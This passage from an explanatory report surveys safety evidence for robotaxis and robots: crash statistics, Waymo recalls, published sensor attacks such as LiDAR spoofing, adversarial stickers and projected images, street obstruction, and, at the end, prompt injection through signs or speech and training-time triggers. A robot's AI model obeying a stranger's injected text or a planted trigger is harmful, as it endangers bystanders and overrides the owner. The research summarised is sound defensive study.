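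Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters, counting only airbag crashes for both Teslas and other cars. He found that Teslas using the company's assistance systems travelled about three times as far between crashes as other cars, rather than the original ten. The apparent reduction in crashes per mile therefore falls from 90% to 67%.

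Benedetti warned that even this does not mean FSD is three times safer. The average Tesla was 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for the average American vehicle, and newer cars of any make have more safety features. Drivers use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and can switch it off when traffic gets difficult. Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was on in the five seconds before it, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds.

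In November 2025 Tesla removed its older Autopilot system from the calculation and lowered its claim to seven times safer, but it kept the airbag mismatch. If the mismatch still inflates the result by a factor of three, correcting for it would reduce the claim to about 2.3 times safer, before adjusting for differences in roads or the age of the cars.

Tesla has used similar claims to seek approval for FSD in Europe. It sent its safety report to the Dutch vehicle regulator, RDW, in November 2024, according to The Star's *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). In April 2026 it gave European regulators a new study, which Reuters examined that October in a report carried by Claims Journal, *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026).

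The new study compared Tesla's professional drivers, who used FSD, with ordinary Tesla owners. The professionals had driven at most a few hundred thousand miles. At the American death rate, 300,000 miles would produce about 0.003 deaths, so the study could not have detected any effect on deaths. Tesla instead compared signs of risky driving, such as hard braking, honking and infrequent use of the indicators. Seven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the work for Reuters said it provided no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes. They considered honking and indicator use poor measures of danger. Hard braking is a better measure, but its link to crash rates is not well established either.

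MotorBox's *Tesla FSD in Europa* reports that the study includes a warning not to treat its results as proof of cause and effect. RDW still recommended approval and maintains that FSD can improve safety if drivers use it properly. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it against the crash details RDW reviewed. Euronext reported that RDW is withholding those details as commercial secrets.

Tesla's robotaxis need a separate assessment, since FSD's record includes the work of supervising drivers. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate in February that the robotaxis crashed four to eight times as often as human drivers. But robotaxi reports include minor contact, so the crashes being compared are not equally severe. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a police report, as IIHS found for other companies, the ratio would fall to between 0.9 and 1.8. The estimate also came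 from a small fleet that had nearly always carried a safety monitor, so it doesn't show how safe Tesla's cars are without one.

By mid-October, those Tesla cars had driven about two million miles in Austin. Human drivers would have had about seven injury crashes over that distance, according to Waymo's benchmark for the city. If the Tesla cars had also had seven, their true crash rate could be anywhere from 60% lower than the human rate to twice as high. Two million miles is therefore enough to detect only a very large difference.

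### When the car does the wrong thing and nobody is hurt

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no known trouble with school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus still had its stop sign out. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the filing for a recall of 3,067 vehicles.

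The first known case of a Waymo passing a stopped school bus came on 22 September 2025. That month an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo driving round a school bus, which led NHTSA to open an investigation, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated the software in every car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

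Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses illegally after the update. The school district in Austin had counted 20 illegal passes during the school year, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), and the NTSB is examining further cases there from January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Different faults can cause the same violation, so correcting the car's own predictions would not prevent one caused by a remote agent's wrong answer.

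NHTSA is also reviewing two other concerns about self-driving cars near schools. It opened an investigation after a Waymo struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. In October it began evaluating a petition, DP26010, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) gives the number of cars as about 1,000 and lists no crashes. The petitioner supplied three video links, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

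Waymo's software detected flooded roads but responded badly to them. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, registered that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes an interim remedy that used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not make the cars stop at deep water, so it works only if someone predicts where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

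The most serious failures were on freeways, where Waymo began offering driverless rides in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, as calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Freeway collisions are more severe because a car at 65 mph carries nearly five times as much energy as one at 30 mph.

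On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix, and five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

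Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight, and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June.

The next filing lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's (2026) *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that on 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

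California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a recall over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month it was still working on a permanent remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents.

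Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over how its cars respond to police directing traffic at junctions. In May, a Waymo had stopped at an officer's signal, but something then briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. A human driver would assume the officer was still there and still wanted the car to wait. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that both recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo had finished updating the cars for the second recall by 6 November.

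Human drivers also pass school buses illegally and drive into construction zones. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the 2025 recall. A fair comparison would need the number of illegal passes per encounter with a school bus, for both human drivers and Waymo's cars, and the recall filing includes neither rate. Even if Waymo's cars passed buses illegally less often than people do, the company would have good reason to correct a known software fault.

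### One fault, thousands of cars

If a cone layout confuses one Waymo, the next is likely to make the same mistake because it runs the same software release, whereas a layout that confuses one human driver in a thousand probably won't confuse the next. Suppose that people drive into one in every thousand construction zones they pass, at random, and that a fleet's software fails at one layout in every thousand. The average rate is the same, but the people's errors are spread over many sites and nights, while the fleet may send car after car into one site where a crew is working. Waymo's seven incursions on 18 May fit this pattern, as did the cars that stopped during San Francisco's power cut.

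A shared fault can also make the usual confidence intervals for crash rates too narrow. These intervals assume that crashes are independent, which is reasonable for unrelated collisions on ordinary streets but not when one defect causes several crashes in a night.

No number of past miles can reveal a fault that the next software update introduces. The feature behind the school-bus violations was in the cars before August 2025, but it became harmful only after a change elsewhere in the software. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. The 82% figure is therefore an average across many past versions rather than a measure of the current one.

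Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo updated its whole fleet within 12 days of finding the school-bus fault, while no one can correct a bad habit in three thousand human drivers that quickly. The benefit depends on whether the repair addresses the right cause and covers similar situations. Waymo updated every affected car within weeks of the May incidents, but the update did not prevent the incursions in the autumn.

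### Do fewer crashes justify deployment everywhere?

Robotaxi companies have a serious argument for expanding quickly, which is that delay leads to more injuries. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 841 more injury crashes over the 271 million miles its cars have covered. Waymo also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

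There is good evidence that self-driving cars reduce injuries on city streets. Extending the argument "everywhere" assumes that the reduction will hold in other places. The size of the benefit depends on how dangerous human driving is in each place. By Waymo's rates, its cars avoid about six injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but about 1.4 in Phoenix. There is no comparable record for heavy snow, and on freeways the software repeatedly failed in a situation that city driving had not prepared it for.

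It also assumes that one company's results apply to another's cars. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies in its study did not publish their mileage, and federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles. Senator Markey's office (2026) has pressed NHTSA to close gaps in its data.

A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may cause a death without hitting anyone, and The Verge Today notes that such incidents rarely appear in the crash data that companies must report. Extra road travel can also cause harm. A robotaxi trip probably adds injuries if it replaces a train journey, though it probably prevents some if it replaces a car journey.

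The last assumption is that deaths will fall along with injuries. This is plausible because robotaxis do not drink, text or fall asleep. Waymo also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation tests software only in the situations its designers include. These were crashes that people had caused, and software may cause different ones.

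The record therefore supports expanding Waymo's service on city streets like those it already serves, but each new kind of road or weather needs separate evidence. California's order is roughly consistent with this, since it bars the cars from freeways but lets them keep driving on city streets.

The separate evidence is hard to gather. Waymo continues to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel, but a small test fleet seldom meets rare situations. The 11 closed-lane incidents took place over 40 days in a fleet of about 4,500 cars. At that rate, a test fleet of 100 cars making similar journeys would have about one such incident every five months. A month of testing without one would be little evidence that the next repair had worked, so Waymo would also have to stage closures on a track or in simulation.

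### Delivery robots and humanoids

No public record allows a similar comparison for delivery robots or humanoids, so the evidence is limited to individual cases. The federal crash-reporting order covers motor vehicles on public roads, and the police rarely write a report when someone trips on a pavement.

Delivery robots have been involved in collisions and have reportedly blocked people's way. In 2024 a Starship robot knocked over an employee at Arizona State University, and that December a Waymo and a Serve Robotics delivery robot collided at low speed in Los Angeles. In 2019 a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh said she could not leave the road because a Starship robot had stopped on the kerb ramp. The university there paused its trial, and Starship disputed her account.

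A delivery robot is much less dangerous than a car in a direct collision. A 50 kg robot at 6 km/h carries about 70 joules of energy, while a two-tonne car at 50 km/h carries nearly 200,000. The robot is more likely to injure someone by causing a fall, which can be serious for an older person. A useful safety record would include falls, blocked ramps and impacts per pedestrian passed, because miles driven on empty pavement at night are very little evidence of safety.

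There is even less evidence about humanoids, and most of it is videos and allegations. In 2025 a widely shared video showed a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree thrashing about on its tether while two people stood nearby. In a lawsuit that November, a former safety engineer at the American company Figure alleged that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure rejected his claims. Neither case shows how often humanoids injure people.

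A humanoid robot can hurt someone just by falling over. If a 60 kg robot's centre of mass drops 0.9 m, the fall releases about 530 joules, more than seven times the energy of the moving delivery robot. A humanoid that mostly stands at a table travels little, so its injury rate should be measured per hour spent near people rather than by distance travelled.

The rule of three also applies to robots. If a maker reports 10,000 hours around people without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as 3 injuries in 10,000 hours. At that rate, a thousand robots working eight hours a day would average 2.4 injuries a day.

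### Accident records and deliberate attacks

Crash rates are much weaker evidence about attacks than about accidents, because an attacker chooses when and where to act. If no attack succeeded in 271 million miles, the cars might be hard to fool, or perhaps nobody capable had tried. The rule of three doesn't show which is true, because it counts each mile as an independent test and most miles involve no attacker.

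Crash records may already include an attack that nobody recognized as one. Crash reports describe the impact and the damage, so investigators would have to examine the raw sensor data to tell a deliberate false signal from an ordinary false detection.

Shared software also helps attackers, since a weakness in one robotaxi is likely to exist in every other car running the same release. Accident records are poor evidence about attacks, so researchers attempt attacks themselves, usually on a closed track or in a laboratory, and measure how often they succeed.

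## Deceiving sensors and blocking robots from the street

An attacker in the street can deceive a self-driving car with light, a radio signal or a printed pattern, or block it by standing in front of it. Researchers have studied deception far more than obstruction, but almost all known incidents outside research involve obstruction, vandalism or theft.

### What each sensor measures

An ordinary camera records the colour and brightness of light from each direction but doesn't measure distance. Software has to work out from the image what an object is and how far away it is, so it can mistake a good enough picture of a pedestrian for a real one.

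When a LiDAR pulse returns after a time t, the object that reflected it is at distance

d = ct / 2,

where c is the speed of light. A pulse from an object 30 m away returns after 200 nanoseconds. If a false pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the sensor records something at 15 m. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the sensor accepts the false pulse because it arrives through the same physical channel as a real reflection.

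Radar does something similar with radio waves, and it also measures speed from the change in their frequency. A false echo could make the radar detect a vehicle that isn't there or measure the wrong speed for a real one.

A satellite positioning receiver calculates its location from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and most civilian ones carry no proof of origin, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. A timing error of one microsecond corresponds to a distance error of 300 m. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an attack in which false navigation signals make a car leave its planned route. The car's cameras and LiDAR would still detect pedestrians on the wrong route. The danger is greater if the car also relies on the satellite position to choose its lane.

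Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal, while jamming drowns out the true one. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), jamming is easy to do but usually easy to detect, because the number of points the LiDAR measures changes abruptly. Spoofing is harder to notice, but it requires precise aim and timing throughout the attack.

A false object in a car's sensor data can cause needless hard braking. It can also hold the car at a junction while the light is green, according to *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022). If an attacker instead makes a real object disappear from the LiDAR data, the car may drive into it.

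### Adversarial patterns, dirt and glare

An adversarial pattern is an arrangement of colours or shapes that someone has computed to make a model give a wrong answer. In outline, the attacker looks for the pattern p that solves

maximise E[ L( f(T(x, p)), y ) ],

where x is the scene, y is the correct answer, f is the model, and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. T stands for random changes in angle, distance and lighting, and E is the average over those changes. The average matters because a robot sees an object from many positions. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, list surviving these changes among the conditions that any physical attack has to meet.

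Dirt, fading or a bullet hole can also make a sign unreadable, but such damage isn't optimised to fool the model. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference optimisation makes by changing the surfaces of objects that a simulated robot arm had to handle. On one set of tasks, the arm failed 15.6% of the time with ordinary objects, 19% to 24% when the objects were a different colour, and 24.6% when they were covered in random noise. With a texture optimised in this way, it failed 95.8% of the time.

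*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) classes a projected picture of a lane line as a plausible false feature, because developers intend the model to recognise lane lines. Models can also recognise false features when there is no attacker. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes one Tesla that slowed to a stop for a Burger King sign it had mistaken for a stop sign, and another that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

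Glare, like a false laser return, can be an accident or an attack. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated why Teslas on Autopilot had crashed into parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented cases. They filmed a car with flashing emergency lights through a Tesla Model 3's front camera and ran the footage through four openly available object detectors. The detectors identified the car with more than 90% confidence when the lights were off, but when the lights were on, the confidence of three of them repeatedly fell below 40%, which can be low enough for software to discard the detection. The effect was strongest in the dark.

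Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detector, so their experiment doesn't establish what caused the crashes. But it shows how someone could use an ordinary hazard to attack cars, since anyone can switch on flashing lights beside a road. Tesla replied that its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws, didn't cover adversarial changes to the environment.

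### Signs and projected images

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A research model misread it as a different sign that they had chosen in 100% of laboratory pictures and 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving vehicle.

This tested only a component, a model that had no control over the vehicle carrying the camera. The model was also a classifier, which names a sign in a picture that already shows one. A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole street scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) notes that these signs did not fool the leading detectors of the time. However, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled the perception system of one commercial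 car in real driving.

*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) tested projected images on a Tesla Model X and on the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera unit that warns the driver but does not drive. The Tesla braked for an image of a pedestrian on the road. In a related test, it stopped in the middle of the road because of a road sign hidden in a billboard advertisement. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), an image had to appear for 0.42 seconds to deceive the Tesla and 0.125 seconds to deceive the Mobileye unit, which is so brief that a driver could easily miss it.

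These results come from tests on whole vehicles, but the software is now about six years old. Robotaxi operators also replied that more highly automated cars carry LiDAR, which does not register a flat image as an obstacle. Cars that rely on cameras alone, as Teslas do, lack this protection.

### Laser attacks on moving cars

Until recently, LiDAR attacks had worked only at short range against sensors that were stationary or moving at no more than 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside device that could track a car 110 m away travelling at 60 km/h. They ran two kinds of test, whose results are easy to confuse.

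In the fast tests, a person drove the car, and the researchers checked whether detection software could find a pedestrian in the LiDAR data. The attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away, which is roughly the braking distance at 60 km/h. If a self-driving car going 60 km/h first detected the pedestrian at that point and took half a second to start braking, it would travel 8.3 m before slowing. Braking at 7 m/s², it would then hit the pedestrian at nearly 40 km/h.

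The slow tests used a small experimental vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. The vehicle normally stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car, but under attack it failed to detect the car and drove into it at 5 km/h. In another run, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there until the attack ended.

The experiments therefore demonstrated the attack at high speed and on a complete self-driving vehicle, but never both at once. The Autoware vehicle detected obstacles using only an older type of LiDAR sensor. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that it did not represent a commercial robotaxi, which might have its own defences.

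Newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats the method that produced the false wall. Some also send pulses in coded pairs so the sensor can recognise reflections of its own pulses. Manufacturers added both features to stop sensors from interfering with each other, but the features make attacks harder too. Sato and colleagues got past the coded pairs on two sensors in stationary tests, removing at least 96% of the points in the target area.

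Their results for one of these sensors on a moving car are weaker than they look. At 60 km/h and 20 to 30 m from the pedestrian, they report that the attack succeeded 50% of the time, but the software missed the pedestrian 51% of the time at that distance without any attack. The attack had a clear effect only at longer distances, where the software normally found the pedestrian.

A false laser signal can also make a robot misjudge where it is, because many robots locate themselves by matching each new laser scan to earlier scans or a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) demonstrated such an attack with a real LiDAR-equipped robot on a long run. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to city streets and building interiors, where the many distinctive shapes had often defeated earlier methods. They also found that motion sensors inside the robot could expose the deception,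 because these sensors measure the robot's movement without an outside signal.

### Patterns that disrupt robot arms

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot movements, so an error in interpreting the images can immediately affect the movement. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) placed a printed patch 18 cm square in front of a real robot arm. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% when putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% when moving a toy tiger between bowls, with 50 trials for each figure. The attacker needed some inside information about the model and a short recording of the robot at work.

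Flat patches lose much of their effect when the camera moves. In simulation, turning the object reduced the failure rate caused by a patch from 100% to about 63%. Chen and colleagues therefore wrapped the pattern around the object. In simulation, their textures made four models fail 65% to 97% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. On a real robot arm with 3D-printed objects, about 67% of tasks failed, compared with 41% to 51% with a flat patch.

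An attacker who doesn't know which model a robot uses can still make it fail, though less often than one who does. When Chen and colleagues computed a texture for OpenVLA, an openly available model, and tried it on a newer model called π0.5, the newer model failed 28% to 37% of the time, compared with 1% to 6% without the texture.

Both groups tested complete robot systems, but these were arms fixed in a laboratory. When an attack succeeded, the arm only failed to finish its task, which is much less serious than hitting someone. Neither experiment shows how a humanoid or delivery robot would respond to such a pattern in changing daylight, with people walking past.

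### Why fooling a component may not fool a car

Several things have to go wrong before a false reading causes a crash. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes these conditions for an attack that makes an object disappear from LiDAR data. The car must give LiDAR more weight than its other sensors, the object must stay hidden almost continuously while the car is close to it, and the planner must then choose an unsafe path. A test of the detector alone covers only some of these conditions.

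Time matters too. Suppose a pattern hides a stop sign in 90% of camera frames, and the car will stop if it recognises the sign even once in 20 frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all 20 is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

or 12%. An attack with a 90% success rate would then fail on about seven approaches out of eight.

Frames are not independent, however. At 20 frames a second, consecutive frames are very similar, with the same sticker, sunlight and angle. A pattern that hides the sign in 90% of frames on average could work throughout 90% of approaches and fail throughout the rest, giving a 90% chance of hiding the sign for a whole approach. It could also always fail in the two frames when the car is closest, which would make that chance zero.

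Real results do cluster this way. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced the stop-sign stickers and tested them on the kind of model they were designed for. The stickers hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 m, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 m. A car would probably have recognised the sign as it got closer, though perhaps too late to stop comfortably.

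In the main part of their study, presented in 2025, Wang and colleagues drove four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 past altered signs at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park. They tried three published methods of hiding stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, testing 30 combinations of attack, sign and car three times each. The attacks succeeded every time in two combinations and failed every time in the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% against sign-recognition models that the attacker had not seen.

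Wang and colleagues identified the cars' memory as a likely reason. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it, whereas planting a false sign takes only one success.

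If the attack succeeds with probability f at each of m independent moments, then

P(real sign stays hidden) = fᵐ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

With five such moments, the results are very different.

| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Planting a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.999% |

Remembering traffic signs protects a car against missing ones but makes it more vulnerable to false ones. A false stop sign might cause only an unnecessary stop, whereas a false speed limit could make a car drive too fast or too slowly for some distance.

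Sign memory cannot fully explain the low success rate, because no attack worked on the one car without it and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. The cars' recognition models probably also differed from those the researchers had used to compute the patterns. Yet one of the successful attacks used the 2018 sticker method, which had worked less than 20% of the time on unfamiliar research models. Tests of individual components usually overstate the danger, but they can understate it for a particular car.

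The researchers also recorded only whether each sign appeared on the dashboard, not whether the car braked. A robotaxi may have stop signs on its map, in which case hiding one from the camera would have much less effect.

### Cones, crowds and stolen deliveries

Stopping a robotaxi takes much less effort. In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco. A car with a cone on its bonnet stopped and did not move until someone removed the cone. The group was protesting against plans to let both companies expand their services.

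People have also stopped robotaxis by standing in front of them. In September 2024 two men in San Francisco blocked a Waymo and pressed the woman inside for her phone number. She was alone and could not drive away. In 2025 a prankster, Riley Walz, got about 50 people to order Waymos to the same dead-end street at the same time. The group used the service as customers do, without touching a car or breaking into any software.

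People have also damaged self-driving cars. Police in Chandler, Arizona, recorded at least 21 attacks on Waymo's test vans over about two years to late 2018, including slashed tyres and thrown stones. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo and set it on fire with a firework. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people burned several more, and Waymo suspended its service in the centre of the city.

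Smaller robots are easier to tip over, cover or carry away. In 2017 an animal charity in San Francisco said that people had thrown a tarpaulin over its wheeled security robot, knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. Delivery robots also carry goods worth stealing. In 2023 two men tried to steal a Serve Robotics robot in Los Angeles, and the police identified them from its camera footage. Such footage helps to deter thieves, but the cameras also record passers-by.

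People could attack a robot dog or humanoid in the same ways, and a push could make it fall on someone. Children may do this without meaning any harm. Dražen Brščić and colleagues reported in 2015 that children in a Japanese shopping centre repeatedly blocked, hit and kicked a wheeled humanoid robot. The researchers reprogrammed it to estimate when this was likely and move towards adults, which reduced the problem. The method works only if adults nearby are willing to intervene.

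### The trouble with always yielding

Anyone can block a robot that always stops for people. If it did not always stop, it could injure someone who has fallen, has not noticed it or cannot move, because its sensors usually cannot distinguish these people from a prankster.

Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning scholar, analysed the problem in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) as a game of chicken. Most pedestrians don't step in front of human drivers because the driver might be drunk, distracted or aggressive. If pedestrians know that a self-driving car will always yield, they can step out whenever they like. Millard-Ball expected this to slow self-driving cars considerably in busy city centres.

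The problem seems manageable so far, since Waymo's cars could hardly have driven 271 million miles if people routinely blocked them. Most people don't want to stand in a road, and blocking traffic on purpose is often illegal. But Waymo's record is little evidence of what would happen in a city where most cars are driverless and everyone knows how they respond.

A rough calculation shows why developers make the cars so cautious. Suppose waiting would delay the passenger by an hour, while moving forward might kill someone with 40 years (about 350,000 hours) left to live. Counting only lost time, the car should wait unless the chance of killing the person is below 1 in 350,000, and no perception system can judge a stranger's intentions that reliably.

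Stopping for people in the street can put the passenger at risk if those people are threatening. A human driver might reverse, sound the horn or edge forward, and could later explain why. A robotaxi can keep its doors locked, alert remote staff and, if the way is clear, reverse or take another route. If people surround it, these measures may not be enough, and the passenger has to wait for the police. A car that edged forward to escape would protect the passenger but could injure someone who was only trying to cross.

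Delivery robots can strike a slightly different balance because their collisions are much less dangerous than a car's. But residents who already object to robots on the pavement would probably not accept one that nudges people out of its way.

### Which attacks have happened outside research

Obstruction, vandalism, arson and theft have happened on public streets. In 2020 *Phantom of the ADAS* stated that attacks using deceptive images against driver-assistance systems had not yet been encountered outside research. Since then, there appears to have been no confirmed case of an adversarial pattern or a false laser signal causing a crash on a public road. In their review of 58 attacks on embodied agents, Liu and colleagues stress that the large number of papers is no guide to the danger, because it measures researchers' interest rather than how often attacks occur.

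Cost probably explains much of the difference. The laser equipment that followed a car at 60 km/h is expensive and requires specialist skill, so someone who only wants to hold up a robotaxi has no reason to use it when a traffic cone works just as well. A cone is no use to an attacker who wants to cause a collision and remain unnoticed.

False satellite signals are the exception because people already transmit them outside research. Ships and aircraft near conflict zones often receive them, and in 2016 phones near the Kremlin showed their location as an airport on the edge of Moscow. The usual targets are drones and other military equipment, but the signals reach every receiver in range, so they could give a self-driving car a false position even if nobody meant to attack it.

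## Hijacking robots through the words they hear and read

A sign can misdirect a robot even when its sensors work perfectly. The software reads the sign correctly, but a language model then treats the text as an instruction. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text, speech or images from an untrusted source as if they came from its user. The problem began with software assistants, which encounter untrusted text mainly on web pages and in emails. A robot in the street encounters it on posters, T-shirts and shop windows, and anyone nearby can add more text.

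Older robots usually took instructions through a separate channel, such as buttons, and used their cameras only for navigation. A language model receives the owner's request and the robot's view of its surroundings as one input. Ma and colleagues trace prompt injection to this lack of strict isolation. Developers can label the owner's part of the input, but the model has to learn to treat that part differently.

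### Where language enters the machine

In some robots, a language model M works as a planner. It receives the task u and a camera picture o, and returns a plan p that names skills from a fixed list, such as "go to the door" or "pick up the cup". Conventional software K then turns the plan into movement a:

p = M(u, o), a = K(p).

An attacker who controls the plan can only make the robot use skills it already has, and other software can inspect the plan before the robot moves. This protection is only partial, because "pick up", "go to" and "release" are enough to drop something heavy on someone. Some planners write program code instead of choosing from a list of skills, which gives an attacker more options.

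A vision-language-action model π produces the movement itself:

a = π(u, o, q),

where q is the position of the robot's own joints. In *PDRVLA* (2026), a recent example, the camera views and the task text enter the model as a single message, and a short sequence of robot commands comes out. The model can first write a description of the scene and its next motion, but it also works without one. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of attacks on embodied agents, note that such models may expose no separate plan, which leaves a safety check with little except the movement to examine. However, a model that has learned only a few household tasks may be unable to carry out an unfamiliar order from a stranger. An attacker would then find it easier to make the robot fail than to make it do something specific.

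Speech raises the same problem. Software often transcribes spoken words before they reach the language model, and the transcript alone does not show whether the words came from the owner, a passer-by or a television.

### Which cars and robots use these models

A machine can use a language model to talk without letting the model influence how it moves. When Tesla added the chatbot Grok to its cars in July 2025, the company said Grok could not issue commands to the car. An update that December let Grok set navigation destinations, so a conversation could change where the car went but not how it drove.

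In December 2025 Waymo described a driving system that includes a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, to help interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A separate component checks the proposed path. Waymo's description shows that the model contributes to driving, but not that written text could change the car's path. In August 2025 the Chinese carmaker Li Auto began delivering cars with a vision-language-action model that drives under the owner's supervision and accepts spoken requests, for example to change speed.

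In 2024, a commercial version of the Unitree Go2 robot dog took voice commands through OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The American company Figure announced in February 2025 that its humanoids used a vision-language-action model called Helix. Aibao, a care robot built around a large language model, talks to patients and runs errands at a long-term care centre in central Taiwan, according to iThome's security conference report *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026). It is less clear whether Aibao's language model also chooses its movements.

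Language models therefore already influence some machines on sale, but not all. Outside research, there appears to have been no confirmed case of a stranger's sign or speech making such a machine hurt someone.

### User, stranger or saboteur

A robot can do harm because its user persuaded it to, because it obeyed a stranger, or because someone tampered with its training. People often call all three "jailbreaks" or "hacks", but each needs a different remedy.

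| | Who causes the harm | When the attack enters | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The robot's own user | During use | The model drops its objections to a harmful request |
| Prompt injection | A third party with a sign or a voice | During use | The model gives a stranger's words the owner's authority |
| Training-time trigger | Someone who altered the training data or the model | Before use | The model has learned to misbehave when a particular input appears |

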